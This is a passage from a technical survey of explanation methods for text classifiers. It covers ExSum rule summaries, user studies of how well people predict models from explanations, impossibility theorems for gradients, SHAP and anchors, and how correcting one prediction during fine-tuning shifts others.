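A belief-guided reader starts with an expectation and adjusts it to the explanations inspected. For positive words, this reader expects those with above-average sentiment scores to have above-average attributions, with both averages taken from those explanations. For stop words, the reader averages the expected range of −0.05 to 0.05 with the observed one. A quantile-fitting reader starts with no expectations and, for each group of words, predicts the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the attributions seen. A word-level reader predicts a separate range for each word seen, from 0.03 below its lowest observed attribution to 0.03 above its highest.

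The table gives the validity of the resulting rules, in per cent, on 1,910 other sentences. Each validity figure is an average over five random draws of explanations. The last column is the baseline after 30 explanations, calculated as 100 minus the sharpness.

| Way of generalising | 1 explanation | 10 | 30 | Baseline at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63 | 71 | 66 | 44 |
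| Belief-guided, stop words | 58 | 56 | 57 | 45 |
| Quantile-fitting, positive words | 45 | 75 | 82 | 74 |
| Quantile-fitting, stop words | 73 | 84 | 86 | 76 |
| Word-level, all words seen | 41 | 68 | 78 | 61 |

A single explanation is a poor guide, and how poor depends on which one is drawn. For quantile-fitting on positive words, the standard deviation between draws was 32 points with one explanation and 6 with 30. With 30 explanations, quantile-fitting also passed 80% for both groups of words, but largely because its ranges had become so wide that they contained three quarters of all attributions.

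Because the belief-guided rules have low validity, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the beliefs are quite incorrect, but the baselines suggest they are less wrong than that. After 30 explanations, the rule based on the belief about positive words beats its baseline by 22 points, the largest margin in the table, while quantile-fitting on the same words beats its baseline by 8. The belief-guided rule also sets its lower limit at an average, which some words will always fall below. The expectation that more positive words get higher attributions is informative, but someone who treats it as a rule will be wrong about a third of the time.

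After 30 explanations, the word-level reader has more than 500 rules, which cover only about half of the words in new sentences. Words with similar meanings get very different ranges, so nobody could understand the model by keeping these rules in mind.

Submodular pick did not help much here. With 30 explanations it raised the word-level reader's coverage from 51% to 57%, but it lowered validity in four of the five rows, by up to 7 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the generally lower validity to common words being under-represented. Submodular pick had clearly beaten random choice in the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues. In one, people chose between a classifier trained on the original 20Newsgroups posts and one trained on a cleaned version. The classifier trained on the original posts scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages collected separately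 (57.3% against 69.0%). People who read explanations chosen by submodular pick identified the better classifier much more often than people who read random ones. In another experiment, crowdworkers deleted misleading words. Those using submodular pick removed 200 words on average, against 157 with random choice, and ended with better classifiers.

The two sets of results are consistent because the tasks differ. Someone looking for accidental clues needs varied examples, since seeing "Posting" once is enough to object to it. Estimating how much the attribution of "the" varies requires many ordinary uses of "the", but submodular pick does not count a word again once it has covered it.

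### A summary in nine rules

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a summary of the RoBERTa classifier by hand, using 300 sentences to choose the rules and tune their ranges. They aimed for 90% validity and as much sharpness as that allowed. When two rules apply to the same word, the one with higher precedence is used. The scores are in per cent, and the range for stop words is an average because it varies from word to word.

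| Words covered | Predicted attribution | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2 | 89.5 | 65.1 |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2 | 91.6 | 83.5 |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1 | 91.9 | 40.0 |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2 | 89.9 | 71.4 |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4 | 90.9 | 28.4 |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 | 47.5 | 90.8 | 23.5 |
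| Words with no sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1 | 90.0 | 15.6 |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4 | 91.2 | 11.3 |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7 | 91.7 | 31.4 |

The nine rules together cover every word in the 1,910 evaluation sentences, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. Attributions picked at random would fall in the predicted ranges about 75% of the time, so the rules do about 15 percentage points better than chance. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding that misses many subtleties.

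The average hides large differences between the rules. The rule for strongly negative adjectives is informative, with a validity of 91.6% against a baseline of 16.5%. The rules for negations and other strongly negative words are also fairly sharp, but the three together cover under 6% of words. The rule for weakly positive words, which make up 15% of the text, beats its baseline by less than 3 points, so it explains almost nothing about them.

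Writing the rules also corrected some first impressions. In early inspection, Zhou and colleagues saw several names of actors and directors with positive attributions, so they wrote a rule for names. Tuning it on more data showed that names have small attributions of either sign. The rule for negations matched expectations: "not", "no" and similar words nearly always have negative attributions, whatever they modify. But raising its validity from 89.5% to 90% would have meant moving its upper limit from 0.002 to 0.1, which would have reduced its sharpness from 65% to 11%.

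Zhou and colleagues unexpectedly found that the ranges for stop words lean positive, meaning that removing a stop word tends to make the prediction more negative. They attribute this to a grammaticality bias, in which masking stop words leaves an ungrammatical sentence and the classifier rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative. No single explanation would reveal this, because the lean is small and shows only across many words. It is less clear whether the bias matters in use, because the ungrammatical sentences come from SHAP's own alterations. A developer would have to test real reviews with missing words to find out whether the classifier also rates those as more negative.

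They also summarised a BERT classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, this time using LIME attributions. Under one rule, a word that occurs in both questions should have similar attributions in each, so the range for one depends on the other. To reach 90% validity, they had to allow a difference of 0.07 when the classifier judged the questions different and 0.18 when it judged them the same. Together, the eleven rules reached 90.0% validity and 29.1% sharpness on about 40,000 new question pairs. An automatic alternative, which gave each word one range around its average attribution, needed more than 2,000 rules. It covered 82.3% of the words and was valid for 84.4% of those.

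Classifiers for tabular data can be much easier to summarise. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) tested anchors, which are rules that fix a prediction, on a simulated user who generalises from a given number of explanations. Two anchors described the model with high precision on 65% of cases in one dataset and 81% in another.

### What a summary costs and leaves out

Each ExSum summary took about three hours, even with a graphical tool that tuned the ranges automatically. That is reasonable for a classifier that a hospital will use for years, but not for one that a developer retrains every day. The rules can be reused after the classifier changes, though, because a program can recompute the attributions and check whether the old ranges still hold.

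The harder problem is that people must choose the word features in advance. The sentiment rules use sentiment scores, parts of speech, name tags, grammatical roles and word frequencies. If the classifier treats "subtitles" as praise, the word's attributions will fall outside the range for words with no sentiment, but the word is so rare that the rule's validity will barely change. Someone has to look through the exceptions and suspect a pattern. A similar problem arises with images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) summarises many explanations by named image segments, such as a dog's eyes, so its summaries depend on which segments have names.

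Word attributions cannot represent interactions between words, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this causes part of the imprecision. In the toy model, a rule that predicts between +0.5 and +2 for "good" is valid for both "good" and "not good" but leaves out the reversal. A more specific rule could cover "good" only after "not", but its author would have to think of the reversal first.

Finally, the three scores measure how well the rules predict attributions, not classes. If SHAP misdescribes the classifier, a valid summary will contain the same error. Even someone who knows all nine rules may be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next review.

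### Testing whether people can predict the model

Researchers have tested that last ability, called simulatability, directly by showing people explanations and then asking them to guess the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed several flaws from earlier tests. Some earlier tests, including Nguyen's, had explained the same texts that people were then tested on, so the explanation could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal explained one set of texts and tested people on another. They also ensured that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label.

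In their forward test, participants studied 16 film-review excerpts with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its output on new excerpts. They then studied the same 16 again with explanations and guessed again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a review and its prediction and guessed the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The classifier was a recurrent network, now dated, and the participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics.

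Across both tests on text, people guessed correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, anchors by 1.7, and a combination of four methods by 3.8. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the study was small and the 95% interval for LIME extends almost 10 points either way, so a useful benefit remains possible. On tabular data, LIME produced a significant gain of 11 points.

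One of their test items shows how a local explanation fails to carry over to an edited text. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the prediction became negative. The anchor applies only to texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no help with the edited version. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, including three that the edit changed. Only 7 of 13 guesses made with explanations were right.

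Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate guesses, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense may be a poor way to tell whether it helps.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a more active role. Its 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do little better than chance at this task, so they have few expectations to mislead them. Participants guessed the classifier's prediction for each review, then tried to change that prediction by editing the review without altering the opinion it expressed. In practice rounds they saw explanations that updated as they typed, but in test rounds they had none. One group's explanations were highlights from a simple linear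 model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. Another group saw the same highlights plus the 20 words that the linear model most associated with each class. The table gives the results for BERT, in per cent.

| Explanation shown in practice | Predictions guessed correctly | Predictions changed in test rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 |
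| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5 | 21.3 |
| The same, with the word lists | 55.7 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the classifier's output. Integrated gradients helped people change predictions while it was on the screen, but not after it was removed, so they had learned about the practice reviews but little they could use on new ones. The word lists, which are global explanations, gave the only significant improvement in changing predictions in the test rounds. Knowing a few words that push the classifier one way is enough to manipulate it, but predicting its output requires weighing every word in the review.

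Zhou and colleagues note that the cause of a negative result in such studies is hard to identify. The explanations may be unfaithful, people may generalise from them wrongly, or people may forget what they learned by the time they are tested, as some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported.

### Predicting language models, and using them as test subjects

Recent studies have examined explanations that language models write themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to variations of a question it had already answered. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was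 irrelevant to the new question. The task was question answering, but a large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is a concern for classifiers too, since confident users have less reason to check.

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the guesses instead. In the same study, language models gained far more from the explanations than people did, an average of 15 to 32 points, though they were tested on a wider range of questions and explained models. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

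*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer another question about the same passage. Giving GPT-5-mini the word with the highest attribution changed its accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points. Giving it the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points, and giving it the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24. Much of the gain from reasoning was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 on average, so most of the benefit came from help with the question.

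In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found the same problem with text classifiers. They re-examined the procedure of *ConSim* (2025), in which a language model studies examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts its output on new texts. The classifier was again wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only a task description and the class names. They had seen none of the classifier's predictions, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Adding LIME attributions or other explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four language models tested. On IMDB, the language models' guesses matched the true labels almost every time, whatever explanation they were given, which suggests that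 they were classifying the reviews themselves.

*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the class behind each label. Although it contained no information about how the classifier worked, it scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with.

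## What can be proved about inferring a model from local explanations

The people in these experiments learned little about a classifier's other predictions from local explanations, but more skilled readers might have learned more. Proofs can remove this dependence on skill by showing which predictions on other inputs a reader couldn't rule out, even if they knew an explanation exactly and reasoned from it without error.

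### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues start with F, the set of all functions that a user considers possible. The user learns the prediction of the actual model f for one input, x₀, and keeps only the functions that agree with it:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The user then sees the explanation E(f, x₀) and keeps only the functions that would also receive that explanation:

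F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Whether the explanation helped depends on which combinations of predictions the functions in F_explain and F_predict can give for a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict with probability above zero. It is fully uninformative if, for every sample size, the two sets allow the same combinations with probability 1.

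Suppose a model's score depends on a single number x and is 1 at x = 2. If the user knows that the model is a straight line, the score at x = 8 could still be anything. If the user also learns that the gradient is 0.5, only one line is possible, and it gives a score of 4 at x = 8. But if the model could be any smooth curve, the gradient at x = 2 doesn't determine the score at x = 8, because a curve can pass through the first point with a slope of 0.5 and then bend to reach any value.

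Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear functions but fully uninformative once the functions may have rapid wiggles, however small. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a line moves it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10.

This test is stricter than faithfulness, because an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules nothing out. The test also depends on what the user already knows. If every function in F has the same gradient, the user learns nothing new from being given that gradient.

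### Results for four methods

The table summarises the main theorems. A decision tree classifies an input by comparing single features with thresholds, one after another, and its depth is the largest number of comparisons it makes for any input. A counterfactual for an input x₀ is another input, ideally close to x₀, that the model puts in a different class.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
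|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope has a limit and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

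The SHAP result concerns a widely used version that fills in missing features with values from randomly drawn inputs. It holds even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature. SHAP describes these models unusually well, because each attribution is exactly what the feature's tree adds at x₀, relative to that tree's average. But the attribution gives no certain information about what the tree adds at other values of the feature.

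Two guarantees make explanations informative even for deep trees. If an anchor has a precision of exactly 100%, the model gives the same class throughout the region it covers. If a counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one, every input closer to x₀ has the same class as x₀. In practice, though, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which cannot rule out a nearer one.

### The proof for SHAP

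SHAP looks well beyond x₀, so it may seem surprising that its values leave other predictions open. It scores inputs that take some feature values from x₀ and the rest from elsewhere. Its values at x₀ therefore depend only on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀, and on the average score over all inputs. Now pick some random inputs and any predictions for them. The proof builds a tree that makes those predictions and still has the original SHAP values at x₀:

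1. The features are continuous measurements, so with probability 1 none of the random inputs shares an exact value with x₀.
2. Draw a box around each random input, small enough to exclude every input that shares a value with x₀. Set the tree's score in each box to the chosen prediction. This is always possible because the tree can be as deep as necessary.
3. These changes shift the average score. Choose another region that excludes inputs sharing a value with x₀, and adjust the score there until the average is back where it was.

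If four boxes each hold 0.1% of the data and the score in each rises by 1, the average rises by 0.004. Lowering the score by 0.04 in a region that holds 10% of the data cancels that increase. The construction fails for trees of limited depth, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions and a large enough sample can use all of them.

### More explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. The reason is again that a flexible function needs only a small adjustment to match one more explanation, and another adjustment is always possible.

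Anchors are an exception if their rules overlap, because two imperfect anchors can together guarantee the class of some inputs. Suppose one rule predicts a class for 100 inputs with 90% precision, and a narrower rule predicts the same class for 20 of those inputs with 50% precision. The ten inputs outside the class are all among those 20, so the other 80 must belong to it.

The theorem only rules out deducing with certainty the class of a particular new input from explanations of other inputs. It does not undermine estimates from random samples, such as test-set accuracy or ExSum's validity scores, which are sound whatever kind of function the classifier is. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some functions improbable without excluding them.

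### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

A user may have a simpler question, such as whether the score would rise if one feature of x increased slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that users can't reliably answer even this question with any attribution method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients.

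Completeness is the property described for integrated gradients: the attributions add up to the score for x minus the baseline's score. Here the baseline can also be a collection of inputs, in which case its score is an average. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. In such a model, the two properties together fix every attribution:

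attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The formula compares the score at x with the score at the baseline, which may be far away, and does not use the scores at values just above or below xⱼ. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and the baseline is 0. Near 1, model A's score equals the feature's value z and model B's equals 2 − z, so increasing the feature raises A's score and lowers B's. Both models score 1 at z = 1, and if both also score 0 at the baseline, the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. If A scored 3 at the baseline instead, the feature's attribution in A would be −2, although A's behavior near z = 1 would be the same.

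Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and receives that attribution. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of x, and a class of models flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. So no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from these attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing for every model in the class.

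A guarantee for every model is a demanding standard, so they also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method beat random guessing on images. Training therefore did not remove the problem, at least for these networks and questions.

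The gradient's successes are consistent with the theory, because gradients are linear but not complete and do not depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. It can still be uninformative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, because the neighbourhood in which it is a good guide may be too small to contain any other input of interest.

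For tasks like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. A test with n random queries never raises a false alarm, and in the worst case it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Five queries give a probability of 92% when L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

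### How much data an auditor needs

Someone outside the company that runs a model may not be able to choose queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs, with the model's prediction and the company's explanation for each. The auditor could be a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received.

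They treat a local explanation as a region around an input x and a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. An anchor fits this definition because its rule defines the region and its classifier predicts a single class throughout it. Gradient methods and LIME fit loosely because they provide a linear classifier but only imply the region. SHAP does not fit because it has no definite region. The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit.

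To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the smallest region contains a share λ of the data, an auditor needs roughly 1/λ inputs in the worst case, and that roughly that number times a factor that depends on the accuracy required is enough. If an anchor covers one review in 500, a test set of 12,500 reviews contains about 25 to check it against. No realistic sample will contain a second review from a region that covers one in a billion.

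Small regions are hard to avoid when a simple classifier approximates a complicated model. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. In 20 dimensions, 3¹⁻ᵈ is less than one in a billion.

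These bounds apply to auditors who rely on random inputs. A developer who owns the classifier can write and run as many texts containing "not" and "bad" as needed. This is why Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that external auditors need more access to the model. Even with more access, low local loss would not make an explanation trustworthy, since the explanation could match the model and still mislead people in other ways.

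### Computing local and global explanations

If local explanations reveal so little about the rest of a model, one alternative is to compute a global explanation directly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to compute local and global explanations when each feature is either present or absent. A local sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes one prediction, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason does this for every input.

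In the toy model from earlier, a text is positive only if it contains "good" and lacks "not". For the one-word text "not", either the presence of "not" or the absence of "good" is enough to make the prediction negative, so the prediction has two minimal local sets of features. Across all texts, the only minimal global set is "good" and "not" together. Bassan and colleagues prove that every model whose predictions vary has exactly one minimal global set, while the number of minimal local sets for one prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features.

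They also found a precise link between local and global explanations. A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip one prediction. The smallest set that includes at least one feature from every local contrastive reason is the smallest global sufficient reason. Local explanations therefore determine this global one, but only if they include the contrastive reasons for every possible input.

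The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. Computers can solve polynomial-time problems efficiently, at least in principle. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder.

| Model | For one prediction | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
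| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For a linear model, the local task is easy because each feature contributes its weight times its value to the prediction. For trees and neural networks, the global task is easier because it has only one minimal set to find.

A global sufficient reason is easier to compute but not necessarily more useful, because it must include every feature that ever affects a prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it often includes nearly all features. For a sentiment classifier, it could include most of the vocabulary.

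They therefore study a looser version, in which fixing the chosen features has to preserve the prediction only with a certain probability, averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average, but it can lower the probability for a single prediction. If the four toy texts are equally likely, three of them are negative, so the class of "not good" has a probability of 75% before anything is fixed. Fixing the presence of "good" lowers this to 50%, because "good" alone is positive. Averaged over all four texts, the probability of preserving the prediction rises from 62.5% to 75% when this feature is fixed.

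Because the average never falls, a program can start with all the features and discard them one at a time as long as the probability stays high enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that, on a fixed dataset, this procedure finds a set from which no feature can be dropped, and that it runs in polynomial time for any model, including neural networks. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks. The procedure still produces only a list of features, so it would show that "not" matters without showing that it reverses "good".

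### From tabular data to text

Günther and colleagues leave text to future research, so we can only infer that their theorems apply to sentiment classifiers, and that inference is safer for some methods than for others.

The argument about gradients also applies to text classifiers. A classifier with a maximum text length accepts only finitely many texts, so gaps separate the embeddings of different texts. A differentiable function can change slope within the gap around one text without changing its score for any other. If the classifier could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one text therefore tells us nothing certain about its scores for other texts.

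The proof for SHAP does not carry over directly. Its first step requires inputs that share no feature value with x₀, but any two reviews agree about many words, if only because both lack them. The versions of SHAP that delete words do reveal something about fragments of the text. For "not good", the attributions of +0.5 and −2 add up to the text's score of −1.5, so the empty text must score 0. The attribution of "good" then gives

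½ [v("good") − 0] + ½ [−1.5 − v("not")] = 0.5

so "good" alone must score exactly 2.5 more than "not" alone, whatever the classifier. But real reviews are rarely fragments of one another, and, as with "subtitled", the attributions place no limit on the scores of texts that contain other words.

SHAP can also distinguish between models that give the same output on every real text. Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together, in half of all texts. One classifier gives a score of +1 if "Angeles" is present and −1 if not, and a second does the same with "Los". They agree on every real text, but when both words are present, SHAP gives "Angeles" an attribution of 1 and "Los" 0 for the first classifier, and the reverse for the second. The difference comes entirely from texts that contain only one of the words. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for two features that are always equal.

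Averaging over many texts doesn't help here. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes the common practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values and discarding features with small averages. In this example, the averages are 1 and 0 for one classifier and 0 and 1 for the other, although the two classifiers behave identically on real texts.

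Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes that features vary continuously. They expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. A similar failure can still occur when words interact. In "not good", SHAP gives "good" an attribution of +0.5, but deleting "good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5.

### Knowledge that would make explanations informative

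Trained text classifiers have regularities that an arbitrary function need not have. They usually give similar scores to similar reviews, and the ExSum rule for strongly negative adjectives held on new sentences far more often than chance would predict. But users can deduce something from such regularities only if they can state them precisely enough to rule out other functions. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They object to relying on explanations in high-risk or legal settings without further information about the model.

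One useful piece of information is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the score at any other input y satisfies

| f(y) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀) · (y − x₀) | ≤ (β/2) ‖y − x₀‖²

With β = 2, a prediction based on the gradient is off by at most 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, but could be off by up to 9 at a distance of 3. For a text classifier, the limit helps only if replacing a word moves the embeddings a short enough distance. The limit need not hold everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how much the gradient changes within that radius.

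A developer can obtain a different kind of guarantee by checking every text within a certain number of edits of the original. With BERT's vocabulary, a 20-token review has about 610,000 variants that differ in one token. If the classifier gives them all the same class as the original, no single replacement can change the prediction, and any two-token replacement that changes it is a nearest counterfactual, measured by the number of tokens replaced. At the price Valdes Gonzalez measured for the best encoder on film reviews, running all the one-token variants would cost about $20, and running all the two-token variants nearly $6 million.

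## How correcting one text changes predictions on others

A developer who finds a wrong prediction often corrects it by training the classifier further on that text. The classifier uses the same weights for every text, so an update that raises the score of one review also changes the scores of others, including reviews that nobody has inspected.

### Four reviews

A very simple classifier can show the effect. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and labels the text positive if the sum is above zero. Suppose "good" has a weight of +1.0, "bad" −1.2, "not" −1.4 and "plot" 0. The table gives the scores of four reviews before and after two possible fixes for "not bad".

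| Review | True class | Before | "Not" and "bad" each raised by 1.4 | Weight of +3 added for the pair "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | positive | −2.6 (wrong) | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| "not good" | negative | −0.4 | +1.0 (wrong) | −0.4 |
| "bad plot" | negative | −1.2 | +0.2 (wrong) | −1.2 |
| "good plot" | positive | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Correct | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Training raises the weights of both words by the same amount. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to how fast the score changes with that weight, and the score of "not bad" depends equally on "not" and "bad" and not at all on the other two weights. To bring the score from −2.6 to above zero, each of the two weights has to rise by more than 1.3. "Not good" turns positive once "not" has risen by more than 0.4, and "bad plot" once "bad" has risen by more than 1.2, so any step large enough to correct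 "not bad" misclassifies both of these reviews.

Some of this damage is unavoidable. The scores of "not bad" and "good plot" add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the scores of "not good" and "bad plot". If all four predictions were right, the first total would be positive and the second negative, but the two totals are always equal. So no choice of word weights can get more than three of the four right. However, raising "not" alone by 2.8 would have corrected "not bad" and broken only "not good". The second error occurs because gradient descent splits the change between "not" and "bad".

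The pair weight avoids both errors because no other review in the table uses it. For the same reason, it doesn't correct "hardly bad". If "hardly" has a weight of 0, that review still scores −1.2 with the pair weight, whereas the change to the word weights that breaks "bad plot" corrects it by raising its score to +0.2. Less spillover isn't always better, since a classifier whose corrections never affected other texts couldn't generalize beyond its training set.

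Adding a pair weight also doesn't keep a fix from affecting other texts unless the word weights don't change. An ordinary gradient step on "not bad" would raise the pair weight and both word weights equally. Raising each by 0.9 gives "not bad" a score of +0.1 but also raises "not good" to +0.5. A later section covers the additional restrictions needed to keep a fix within its intended scope.

### The same effect in a neural network

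Let s(x) be a network's score for text x, with positive scores meaning the positive class, and let ∇s(x) be its gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient lists how fast the score changes as each weight changes, unlike the gradients in attribution methods, which concern changes to the input. Let y be 1 if the text is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let p(x) be the probability that the network gives to the positive class. With the usual loss function, one training step of size η on x changes the weights θ by

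Δθ = η (y − p(x)) ∇s(x)

If the step is small, the score of another text x′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

Δs(x′) ≈ ∇s(x′) · Δθ = η (y − p(x)) × [∇s(x) · ∇s(x′)]

The bracket is the inner product of the two gradients. To compute it, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version for any number of classes, with an additional factor because the probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing by the same formula for x itself removes the step size:

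Δs(x′) / Δs(x) ≈ [∇s(x) · ∇s(x′)] / [∇s(x) · ∇s(x)]

In the word-weight classifier, the gradient is 1 for each word in the review and 0 for the rest, so the inner product is the number of words two reviews share. "Not bad" shares two words with itself, one with "not good", one with "bad plot" and none with "good plot", so when its score rose by 2.8, the others rose by 1.4, 1.4 and 0. The formula is exact here because the score is a sum of weights.

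In a neural network, each layer adds its own part to the inner product. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) explains that the part from the word embeddings still depends on shared words, because a text has non-zero gradients only for the embeddings of words it contains. For one pair of sentences in that paper, the shared word "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of a total of −9.2, where a minus sign means that training on one sentence raises the loss on the other. The final linear layer's gradient is proportional to the feature vector f, so that layer contributes an amount proportional to f(x) · f(x′). The predictions on two reviews with no words in common can therefore move together if the network gives the reviews similar features.

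A shift in score changes the predicted class only if the score crosses zero, so a weak link to the corrected text is enough to flip the prediction for a text already close to the boundary. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected an answer that FLAN-T5, a now-dated language model, gave to a multiple-choice question about research methods. The model then stopped classifying "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. Before the fix, the score of the word "duplicates" was only 0.07 above that of "not". The fix lowered "duplicates" by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, which reversed their order. On the corrected question, the fix lowered both scores by more than 3 points, but neither word was a plausible answer there, so nobody looking at that question would have noticed.

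### When the approximation fails

The derivation assumes each score changes linearly with the weights. The resulting error grows roughly with the square of the step size, so it is negligible for one small step but can be large for a big one. Repeated steps cause a second problem because the gradients change from one step to the next. Jin and Ren used 30 steps to correct one prediction error when they trained more than the last layer.

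The effect on x′ also depends on the optimiser. Most developers fine-tune with Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show that early in training Adam comes close to using only the sign of each entry in ∇s(x), so ∇s(x′) · sign(∇s(x)) replaces the inner product. Correcting x may therefore change the prediction on x′ by a different amount than correcting x′ would change the prediction on x, even when the classifier is equally wrong about both.

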